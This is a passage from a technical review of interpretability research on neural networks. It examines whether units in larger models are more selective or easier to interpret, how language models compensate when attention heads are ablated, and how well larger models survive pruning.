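The allocation model implies that matched neurons carry the most important features, so removing them should harm the model more than removing other neurons. Dravid and colleagues set the activity of all 2,672 matched neurons in Pythia-160M to zero. As a control, they did the same to 2,672 unmatched neurons with the same distribution across layers, and repeated this with five random selections. Removing the matched neurons increased the model's perplexity far more than removing the unmatched ones.

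The result supports the prediction for a small model, but the researchers report no such test for the large ones. It also concerns the group as a whole, so a few essential neurons could cause most of the damage. Nandan and colleagues found that universal neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small had a disproportionate effect. If matched neurons have near-duplicates that also have matches, removing the whole group removes the backups too. The damage could then be large even if removing most of these neurons individually would do little harm.

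Nandan and colleagues report a more extreme contrast. In GPT-2 small, removing the roughly 5% of MLP neurons that were universal changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing all the others had little effect. If this is right, about 95% of the MLP neurons are largely redundant, which would be remarkable for such a small model. Other researchers should replicate the result before anyone relies on it. Dravid and colleagues' control does not test it, because they removed only about 8% of the unmatched neurons at a time.

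### How matching affects the result

Matching neurons across models may itself favor clean neurons. A neuron dominated by one common feature is likely to have a close counterpart in another model, while a neuron that mixes 20 features will have one only if the other model mixes them similarly. Matched neurons should therefore look cleaner than the rest at any given model size, even if scale has no effect.

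Dravid and colleagues accept this link and build it into their theory, in which matching filters for isolated features. Their main claim is that the gap widens with scale, which the filter does not obviously explain. The measure based on outgoing weights also supports this claim, since matching uses only activity. The measure based on activity is less independent of the matching, because rare bursts of strong activity also heavily influence the correlations that determine the matches.

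The filter might still become stricter in larger models, because each neuron has more competitors and a weak pair is more likely to be replaced by another match. The controls with untrained networks and scrambled inputs address the number of matches, but not the selectivity of the neurons that remain. Drawing the same number of neurons at random from every model before matching could test whether competition explains the gap. If the gap still widened with size, stricter competition could not be the reason.

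The one-to-one rule creates a different problem, because copies of a neuron can lower the matched share. Suppose a small model has one neuron for French and a larger model has ten nearly identical ones. If the partner model has only one French neuron at both sizes, that neuron can match only one of the ten, and the other nine will probably be unmatched despite being just as selective. *Rosetta Neurons* allowed for such copies by accepting several close neighbours and grouping similar units. In the later study, looser matching left the exponents nearly unchanged, which suggests that copies are not the whole explanation. However, the researchers did not count how many of the unmatched neurons were copies.

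A neuron can also lack a match because the other model divides a feature differently. One model might have separate neurons for French legal texts and French news, while another separates formal from informal French. All four neurons could be specialized without having a close match in the other model. Some features may recur only as directions across many neurons. Dravid and colleagues also note that circuits and attention heads may perform shared computations that their method would miss.

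The unmatched population could therefore contain mixed neurons, spare copies and specialized neurons found in only one model. In the allocation model, the unmatched neurons are not redundant, because they carry the long tail of features that have no neuron of their own. To find out how much of the population is redundant, researchers would have to try to reconstruct each unmatched neuron's activity from the rest of its layer, in models of different sizes.

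## Whether units of larger models are easier to interpret

Dravid and colleagues found that matched neurons become more selective with scale, but these neurons are a shrinking minority. A unit picked at random from a large model will usually be unmatched. Several studies have tested how well people or AI systems can interpret such ordinary units. Most found that units in larger models were no easier to interpret, and some found that they were harder.

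### Choosing between two images

Larger models could be expected to have more interpretable units for two reasons. Image models trained on more data make more human-like decisions, so their units might respond to things that people recognize. A model with more units also has less need to represent several features with the same unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether scale helps with a psychophysics experiment, which measures perception through many simple, controlled judgements.

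A participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it very little. The strongly activating images were either photographs or synthetic images optimized to activate the unit. The participant had to pick which of two new images activated the unit more. A unit's score was the share of correct answers, so guessing would give 50%.

The researchers chose nine models that differed in several ways.

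| Difference | Models compared |
|---|---|
| Parameters | from GoogLeNet (6.8 million) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Width and depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Type of building block | ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer ViT-B |
| Training images | ResNet-50 and ViT-B with about 1 million, and CLIP versions of both with 400 million |
| Resistance to adversarial images | ResNet-50 and a robust version |

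More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses on 767 units, about 85 from each model. About 76,000 of the responses passed every quality check.

All nine models scored about 80% with photographs as examples. None did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, and the newer ConvNeXt and ViT designs did slightly worse. Neither the extra width of WideResNet-50 nor the larger training set made a practical difference. Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every model.

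A score of 80% overstates how easy the units are to understand, because the two new images came from the extremes of each unit's activity. In two models, the researchers replaced them with images from around the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit strongly. Scores fell sharply, and with synthetic examples they dropped almost to chance. The units that people understood best in the easier test were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder test.

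In both CLIP models, later layers were clearly easier to interpret than early ones, a difference the averages hid. This difference was much smaller in the same designs trained on fewer images, so more data may have made some layers easier to interpret at the expense of others.

The task has a flaw that makes small differences between models unreliable. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which contain almost no information about what activates it. Participants should then have scored 50% by chance, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently because they could rule out an image that resembled the weakly activating examples. In the original study, participants had scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Relative to the new baselines,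 the order reverses, with ViT-B/32 about 27 points above and ResNet-50 23 points above.

Colin and colleagues designed a different test, in which people click on the part of a new image where they expect a feature to be active. They tested directions found by sparse autoencoders instead of single units. Chance on this test is a score of 50. Of two vision transformers trained on labelled images, the smaller scored 80.3 and the one twice as wide scored 86. Written descriptions fitted the features of both models equally well. Four newer models of the larger size, trained with other objectives, scored between 71 and 79.7. The training objective therefore mattered at least as much as size, though one pair of models is weak evidence about size.

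The 2023 study covered only a thirteenfold range of parameters. Vision models with 22 billion parameters already existed, but their weights were not public. The researchers thought larger models were unlikely to change the result.

### An automated score for 835 models

Testing every unit of even one model on people would be expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), replaced the participants with software that estimates how similar two images look to a person. For each new image *q*, the software calculates

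Δ(*q*) = average similarity to the strongly activating examples − average similarity to the weakly activating ones

If *q*₊ is the correct choice and *q*₋ the wrong one, the estimated probability of a right answer is

*p* = σ(α[Δ(*q*₊) − Δ(*q*₋)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and α is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. A unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 pairs of images.

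The scores correlated at 0.80 with human results for individual units. Random variation in the human answers would limit even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. The researchers then used the software to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two models, and new participants confirmed the predictions.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Each model's average fell between about 0.80 and 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Most of the difference between models came from their worst units, since the best units scored about 0.95 in almost every model. In some models, a separate group of units scored barely above chance.

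Within models, wider layers tended to score higher, which Zimmermann and colleagues take as a hint that adding width could make units easier to interpret. But they calculated the correlations from only five groups of layers, and averaging within groups makes a trend look stronger. Wide and narrow layers also tend to be in different parts of a network.

A lower score does not necessarily mean that units mix more features. While a ResNet-50 was being trained, the average score peaked at about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learned simple detectors, such as colour detectors, and later replaced them with more complex ones that are harder to recognize. The software may also benefit from the shortcut that Colin and colleagues found, because it too compares each image with the weakly activating examples.

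### Readable groups in wide layers

Width looks more favourable when researchers count the different concepts that units detect. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, compared the regions where each unit was active with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as "dog" or "road". When they tripled one layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units, many more labelled concepts had a unit that detected them, while accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point. Duplicate units could not have caused this increase, because the count includes each concept only once.

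Layers of 1,024 and 2,048 units detected few additional concepts. The network may have had no more useful concepts to learn, or the new units may have detected things that had no label. The researchers also warn that the count may favour large networks, since more units give each concept more chances of a match.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, found that a wide layer can be interpretable as a whole even when its individual neurons are not. They used activation atlases, which show what a layer's combined activity represents. To make an atlas, they recorded the layer's activity for many images and placed the records on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the records in each square, and generated an image that would push the layer's activity in the direction of that average.

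Two networks, one with a layer of 20 neurons and the other with a layer of 2,048, recognized handwritten digits with the same accuracy, 99.0%. The wide layer's atlas contained clear digits and distinguished styles that the narrow layer's did not, such as sevens with and without a crossbar. But images generated for single neurons looked less like digits in the wide network than in the narrow one. Results were similar for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the wide network separated cars by colour and horses by the direction they faced, although it was no more accurate than the narrow one.

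This suggests that the information was spread over many neurons. Doimo and colleagues similarly found that almost any large enough random group of neurons can stand in for the whole layer. Casper and colleagues, however, saw no consistent effect of width when they generated images for single units. The method may matter, since synthetic images were also less helpful in the human experiment. A neuron's synthetic image could be unreadable even if the photographs that activate it share an obvious theme.

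Gilboa and Gur-Ari expected that a few neurons in the wide layer might remain as readable as those in the narrow one, but saw no sign of this. However, they looked at randomly selected neurons, which is a poor way to find a small group. If 20 of the 2,048 neurons were readable, as many as the narrow layer has in total, a random sample of ten would miss all of them about 90% of the time.

### Explaining neurons with a language model

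In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) made the best-known comparison for language models. They gave GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the activity marked on each token, and asked for a short explanation. A second model, the simulator, then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), which describes the method in detail, Bills and colleagues also tried substituting the predicted activity into the model to see how much its output changed. This test is stricter but takes more compute, so most of the results use the correlation.

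Most explanations scored poorly. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply as the size of the model being explained increased.

High scores do not guarantee a good explanation either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL responded to the text their explanations described, and whether changing a neuron's activity changed the model's behaviour as the explanation implied. Even the highest-scoring explanations often failed these tests.

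The fall in scores with size could be due to the neurons or the explainer, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Suppose a neuron responds equally to *n* unrelated things, all of them rare, and the explanation describes one of them perfectly. The correlation is then about 1/√*n*, or 0.32 for ten things. Now suppose a neuron responds only to error messages in Python, but the explanation is "Python code", which is ten times as common. The correlation is again about 0.32, so a highly specialized neuron gets the same score as a polysemantic one. Scores will therefore fall with size if larger models have more specialized neurons and the explainer describes them too broadly.

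The low scores may partly reflect the explainer's limits, since scores rose with more capable explainers and GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. There is also evidence that the neurons themselves are hard to explain. Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions that were easy to explain and reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The same explainer could therefore do well on directions that were simple enough, though the search deliberately selected them. OpenAI also suggests that larger models may score worse because their later layers are harder to explain. Comparing layers at the same relative depth would help to test this.

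Repeating the 2023 experiment with current models as explainers could settle more of the question. If stronger explainers narrowed the gap in scores between small and large models, GPT-4's limits probably caused part of it. If scores rose equally at every size, the neurons themselves would be the more likely cause. But later work has largely studied other units. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), for example, applies a similar method to sparse autoencoder features, so the evidence on neurons and model size still comes mainly from the 2023 experiment.

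### Shared words and shared meanings

A neuron that responds to both "river bank" and "investment bank" looks polysemantic if we count meanings, but it may just detect the word "bank". In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much this matters in nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They chose 407 words with at least two distinct meanings and compared MLP activity across four kinds of sentence pairs.

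| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" for money in both | "bank" for money, "bank" of a river |
| Different word | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

In all nine models, activity was more similar for the same word with different meanings than for synonyms. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms. To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa divided this gap by the difference between the most similar kind of pair (same word and meaning) and the least similar (different word and meaning). A positive ratio means a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning.

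In GPT-2, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, as the model used context to determine each word's meaning. Much of the early effect comes from the input, because the word vectors already give a ratio of 0.71 before any processing.

This could distort comparisons between model sizes. In the Pythia family, the first-layer ratio was 0.84 at 1 billion parameters and 0.91 at 12 billion. A measure that counts overlap between meanings might therefore give the larger model's first layer a higher polysemanticity score only because its neurons respond more strongly to spelling.

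The size of the distortion is uncertain. A standard measure flagged some neurons as polysemantic, and about 57% of the input pairs that activated them shared a word. But all the test words had several meanings, so the figure would probably be lower for ordinary text. When the researchers corrected the measure in GPT-2, only about 10% of the flagged neurons no longer counted as polysemantic. They call this a conservative estimate and do not dispute that superposition exists.

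Shared spelling alone does not explain one of their examples. A sparse autoencoder feature responded about equally to both meanings of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and was active on nearly half of all inputs. A detector for the word "foot" would respond to both of its meanings but not to "church".

### Averages that hide a clearer minority

The ratings of ordinary units can all be correct even if the best units improve with scale. Suppose the specialized neurons in the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 in a small network and 400 of 10,000 in a larger one, are also the easiest for people to interpret. The table adds invented scores for the two-image task.

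| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Clear neurons | 100 | 400 |
| Average score of clear neurons | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Average score of the others | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average score of all neurons | 0.63 | 0.615 |

The clear neurons score higher in the large model, but they make up a smaller share of its neurons, so its overall average is lower. If the other neurons also became more mixed, as Dravid and colleagues suggest, the average would fall further.

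A human experiment with 85 random neurons per model would be too small to detect even this decline. The sample from the large model would include only three or four clear neurons. With 30 answers per neuron, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about 0.02, larger than the true difference of 0.015.

Percentiles can also mislead. Only 4% of the large model's neurons are clear, so its 95th percentile falls among the other neurons, while the small model's falls among the clear ones. The 95th percentile would therefore drop from about 0.90 to about 0.60 even though the clear neurons improved. The task also has a ceiling, since a neuron that everyone judges correctly cannot score higher. This may be why the best units looked much the same in most of the 835 vision models. Less extreme test images would leave more room for differences to appear.

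A better design would first identify the potentially clear neurons without using the ratings, for example by matching neurons across models. Researchers would then draw equal random samples from that group and the rest at each model size. Dravid and colleagues did this for vision models with an AI judge, and human raters could repeat it with the harder version of the two-image task. Weighting the two averages by each group's share of the neurons would give the average for the whole model.

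Choosing the 100 neurons with the best ratings from each model would not work as well, because the best 100 of 10,000 will usually have better ratings than the best 100 of 1,000 even if the two models have the same mix of neurons. Some neurons would also be included because of lucky guesses, so researchers would have to test them again on new images.

If researchers have no independent way to find the group, they can find it by testing a large random sample. About 1,250 neurons from the large model would include around 50 clear ones. In a pilot study, Colin and colleagues found that testing more features gave more stable results for a model than collecting more answers on each feature. Researchers could therefore test this many neurons by asking fewer people about each one, then retest the promising ones with more people.

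## How language models compensate when an attention head is removed

Researchers usually test how much a model relies on a unit by removing it, which is called ablation. How easily people can recognize what the unit responds to is not a measure of this reliance. When an attention head is removed, later components can compensate for the loss, which can make an important head look unimportant. Researchers measure this self-repair by comparing the head's own contribution with what the model loses without it.

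### Direct and total effects

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Each head adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate the head's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the correct token's score with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that score when they remove the head and let later layers recompute.

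Suppose a head adds 1.0 directly to the correct answer's score. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the score by 1.0. If the score falls by only 0.6, changes elsewhere in the model have repaired 40% of the loss.

The measured repair is a net figure, because some later components may depend on the removed head's output and contribute less without it. If one component contributed 0.3 less after the removal and others contributed 0.7 more, the measured repair would be 0.4.

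### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied factual recall in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts, such as one that asks for the sport Honus Wagner played. They removed one whole attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured the score of the token that the intact model ranked first.

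The model compensated in two ways. When the researchers removed attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the leading token, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect because other heads grow in importance when some are cut off. The second response came from late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading token's score but lowered it less when attention contributed less to that token.

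In the middle layers, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Attention contributed more when early layers were removed, while at layer 23 nearly all of the response came from MLPs. Compensation also tracked the size of the direct effect most closely at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Removing the earliest layers did great damage even though they had almost no direct effect, because later layers depended on their output.

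### Single heads on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models processing ordinary text, by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. Removing one head is less drastic than removing a whole layer, and ordinary text is a broader test than factual prompts. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest.

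All the models partly compensated for the removal of many of their later heads, but the amount varied greatly. Removing the same head could lower the score by the head's full direct effect on one token and hardly at all on another. Sometimes the score rose because the compensation was larger than the loss. For some heads, the direct effect gave almost no indication of what removal would do. An average compensation of 40% might therefore be accurate for few individual predictions.

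Rushing and Nanda think researchers can still find the main parts of a circuit, because a few components matter far more than the rest. Researchers are more likely to misjudge borderline components.

### Rescaling by the final normalization

Some repair happens without any other head or neuron changing. Rushing and Nanda found it even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later component could respond. The cause is the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number *S* proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, *S*′, and everything that remains grows. For a head in the last layer of such a model,

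change in score = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 10, the head's direct effect is 1.0 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.20 and the second subtracts 1.02, so the score falls by 0.82 instead of 1.0.

On average, normalization restored about 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers. This figure is rough because the researchers limited the share for each token to between 0 and 100%, as the unrestricted averages were too extreme to interpret.

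The ablation method also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, normalization amplified the remaining signal on about 91% of the tokens when the researchers substituted another output, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. Some apparent repair may therefore be a side effect of putting the model in an unnatural state. Researchers can avoid this by holding *S* fixed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed normalization from GPT-2 models in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and researchers could also use those models.

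Normalization seems to matter less in narrower tasks. In models judging whether statements were true, Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they measured to normalization.

### Neurons and heads that suppress less

Much of the remaining repair comes from components that lower the token's score in response to the head, and lower it less when the head is removed.

Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the final MLP layer often accounted for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, the top compensating neuron of the layer's 11,008 restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Which neurons compensated depended on the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons changed slightly in ways that partly cancelled out, so the few large changes do not fully explain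 the compensation.

Attention heads can also suppress tokens. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small that lowers a word's score when the word has already appeared in the text and earlier layers are about to repeat it. After "All's fair in love and", the head lowers the score of "love", which can help the model choose "war".

McDougall and colleagues measured how much suppressing heads contribute to self-repair, using a task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, do most of the copying of the correct name. When McDougall and colleagues removed all three, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the repair.

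Compensation can also happen inside a single head, because a head divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens it reads. If two tokens carry similar information, reducing attention to one shifts some of it to the other, and the head's output hardly changes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) shows that this shift can cause methods that estimate the effect of small changes to underestimate a token's importance.

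### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues had also found backup heads in GPT-2 small, which copy the name when the name movers are gone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how much these heads contribute. In the intact model, the correct name scored 2.57 points higher than the other name. Removing the three name movers reduced this lead only to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backup heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57. About 80% of the growth in the backup heads' importance remained when normalization was held fixed, so normalization played a limited part.

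Testing heads one at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely inactive backup from a useless head. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compares the effect of removing a head before and after the name movers are removed. This method ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the same backups, so the backups were responding specifically to the loss of the name movers.

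Rushing and Nanda suggest that name mover heads and backup heads both respond to a signal that a name still needs copying. When they gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names. The backups also copied names in some ordinary text, so they do more than replace damaged heads.

Some functions may have no such backup. Informal observations by Rushing and Nanda suggest that models do not compensate for heads like those that completed "Dursley" in the toy model. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed circuits related to whether something is alive from four models, then repeated the search that had found them. The search found no compact replacement, though it could have missed a replacement spread over many connections.

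### Spare copies and active compensation

A spare copy does the same work whether or not the other head is present. In active compensation, a component changes what it does when the other head is removed. The table shows how the correct answer's score would change in four simple cases.

| Relationship between heads A and B | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that each add 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
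| Copies feeding a later unit that adds 1.0 if either is present | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| A adds 1.0, and B adds 0.4 only if A is absent | −0.6 | 0 | −1.0 |
| A adds 1.0, and B subtracts 0.4 only if A is present | −0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 |

In the first case, the losses add up. The model may still give the right answer without A because that answer had a large enough lead, but the score falls by A's full direct effect, so there is no self-repair. If B is a backup, removing both heads lowers the score by more than the two separate losses combined. If B is a suppressor, removing it after A does not lower the score further.

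Copies that feed an either-or unit are easy to confuse with backups, because removing both copies also causes a larger loss than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) finds that standard circuit searches do not fully recover such arrangements. Researchers can tell the two apart by removing A and measuring B's output, which grows if B is a backup and stays the same if B is a copy. They can also remove A while holding B at its original output. Compared with removing A alone, this increases the loss from 0.6 to 1.0 if B is a backup and makes no difference if B is a copy.

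In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Copies that only add their signals could not produce this result. The backups' output also grew, which suggests active compensation, though some of the same heads could be copies in other tasks.

### Why a model would compensate

It is unclear why training would prepare a model to compensate for a missing head, since a model never loses one in normal use. Self-repair does not require dropout, though dropout might strengthen it. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause, but McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without it, and McDougall and colleagues report copy suppression in such models too. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that repair of one name mover increased while GPT-2 small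 was fine-tuned on the names task. The paper suggests that dropout may have helped create more backups, but does not test this.

To test their idea that self-repair comes from components that were already opposing one another, Ahmad and colleagues weakened a signal in steps instead of deleting it. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the model's true-or-false verdict. They then moved these neurons' activity from its normal value towards its value for the opposite answer.

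A component that responds only to serious damage should do nothing at first and then switch on, while one that always responds to the signal should change steadily. Of 81 later components, 68 changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those counteracted the signal. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the steps in between, with R² values of 0.65 to 0.91. On the names task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same pattern, and all seven counteracted the change.

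This account can include backup heads, since a head that normally contributes a little, and steadily more as the name movers weaken, would also follow a straight line. However, the evidence from larger models is limited to one true-or-false task, and the relationship was no longer a straight line when the researchers pushed the signal far beyond its normal range.

Opposition between components is also common in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers in five of seven model families partly reversed the output of the layer just before them. When they amplified the earlier layer's output, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed that output, the next layer could instead push in the direction of the missing output. The pattern developed during pretraining. They suggest that one layer adds several candidate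 features and the next removes those that do not fit the context, but they did not test this directly. GPT-2 has backup heads but showed no such pattern between adjacent layers, so correction by the next layer cannot be the only cause of self-repair.

### Repair at different model sizes

The studies from 2022 to 2024 do not establish whether self-repair grows or shrinks with model size. Wang and colleagues and McDougall and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 small, and McGrath and colleagues tested only one model. Rushing and Nanda found repair in models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B but reported no size trend. Their results would be weak evidence for a trend, because repair varied so much between heads and the model families differed in design and training.

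*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) found that larger Pythia models compensated for a smaller share of comparable damage to their attention heads, even though wider models have more heads that could act as backups. This makes self-repair a less obvious explanation for the weak effect of removing the French neuron from the largest Pythia model, though models could compensate differently for a neuron than for a head.

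## Whether larger language models survive heavier pruning

Pruning removes parts of a trained model to make it smaller or faster. Larger models have more parts, so more of them may be spare. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments that remove the same percentage of every model and measure average performance. Results can differ when researchers do equal damage to a single ability, as Gupta and colleagues did.

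### Early pruning studies

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested whether models need all their attention heads. They first removed heads one at a time from a translation model. Of the 96 heads that process the source sentence, only eight made a significant difference when removed, and removing four of those improved the translations. When they removed heads together, the translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT, an early language model, 40% before performance noticeably suffered. Beyond that, it fell sharply. They did not compare models of different sizes.

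Li, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Train Large, Then Compress*, trained and pruned versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with 3 to 24 layers and widths from 256 to 1,536. They set the smallest weights to zero in steps of 15% and retrained the model after each step. The larger models could lose more of their weights with little loss of accuracy. Depth seemed to help more than width, since a model with 24 layers and a width of 768 usually did better than one with 12 layers and a width of 1,536 when both had the same number of weights left. However, the wider model starts with about twice as many weights in its layers, so it must lose a larger share to reach the same number.

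*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) compares two ways of removing half the weights in the layers of OPT models with up to 175 billion parameters. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The paper's own method, also called SparseGPT, estimates which weights matter least, removes them, and adjusts the rest to keep each layer's output as close as possible to the original. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text.

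| Parameters | Intact model | Magnitude pruning | SparseGPT | Change with SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 27.66 | 193 | 36.85 | +33% |
| 1.3 billion | 14.62 | 17,000 | 17.46 | +19% |
| 6.7 billion | 10.86 | 969 | 11.55 | +6% |
| 30 billion | 9.56 | 168 | 9.79 | +2% |
| 175 billion | 8.35 | 43,000 | 8.21 | −2% |

Larger models generally lost less performance than smaller ones when pruned with SparseGPT. Magnitude pruning made every model collapse, and the larger ones generally deteriorated faster. The advantage of size therefore depends on how engineers choose which weights to remove and whether they adjust the rest. In Casper and colleagues' terms, the SparseGPT result is better evidence that larger models are redundant than that they are prunable, because the remaining weights make up for the lost ones only after adjustment.

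In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed whole layers from language models and then briefly retrained them. Llama-2-70B could lose almost half of its layers before its accuracy on question-answering tests collapsed, compared with about 20% for the Qwen models. Larger and deeper models generally tolerated more pruning. The researchers suggest that the smaller models may have had fewer redundant parameters because they had trained on more data for their size. Removing any layers at all reduced performance on mathematical word problems, so question-answering accuracy understates the damage from pruning.

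### How many layers a speech model can lose

Another way to compare models is to set a limit on how much performance may drop and measure how much of each model can be removed within it. Moumen, Sun and Woodland (2026), in *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs*, did this with language models that transcribe speech. They removed consecutive layers, retrained a small part of the system, and allowed the error rate to rise by at most a quarter on each of three test sets.

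| Language model | Layers | Layers removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 1 | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 11 | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 7 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 11 | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 8 | 28.6% |

Much of the apparent benefit of size may come from depth. The larger Llama models clearly tolerate heavier pruning, but they are also deeper. The smallest and largest Qwen models both have 28 layers and differ mainly in width, and the larger one could lose only one more layer than the smaller one.

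Larger models also lost less performance in other recent comparisons, with exceptions. *Reduced Matrix Multiplication* (2026) tested a method that skips part of each matrix calculation. With 80% of the calculation kept, Llama 3.1 70B performed nearly as well as the full model on most tests, while smaller models lost more, especially in mathematics and programming. The pattern varied between model families and tasks. In *Your Transformer Is Secretly Elastic* (2026), larger vision models tolerated more pruning, but for models that convert text to vectors, the model family mattered more than size.

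### Equal damage to one ability

Removing 10% of the heads may take away much of what one model uses for a task and very little of what another uses, so Gupta and colleagues matched the damage across models. On the "Mary" and "John" task, they removed retrieval heads, which find the correct name in the text and raise its score, until the removed heads' direct effects added up to a chosen amount. They then measured how much the correct name's lead fell and how much of the loss the rest of the model repaired.

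The experiment covered six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. When the removed heads had contributed 0.5 points to the lead, the smallest model made up about 0.55 points, so its lead grew slightly. The largest model's lead fell by about 0.38 points. The table shows a second test on 2,000 new prompts, in which the removed heads had contributed about 0.8 points. A negative fall means the lead grew.

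| Parameters | Contribution removed | Fall in lead | Share repaired | Fall in lead with backup heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 |
| 1.0 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 |

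Repair drops abruptly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters instead of declining steadily. A shortage of heads cannot explain the drop, because the three models that repaired all the damage have at most 384 heads, while the other three have more than 1,000. The 1-billion-parameter model repaired the most with only 128 heads. But there is only one trained model of each size, so the exact position of the drop could be due to chance in training.

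Gupta and colleagues found a similar trend when they removed the same number of heads from each model. After they removed the ten strongest retrieval heads, repair fell from about 80% in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. This comparison is less informative because the ten heads contributed between 1.3 and 3.7 points, depending on the model.

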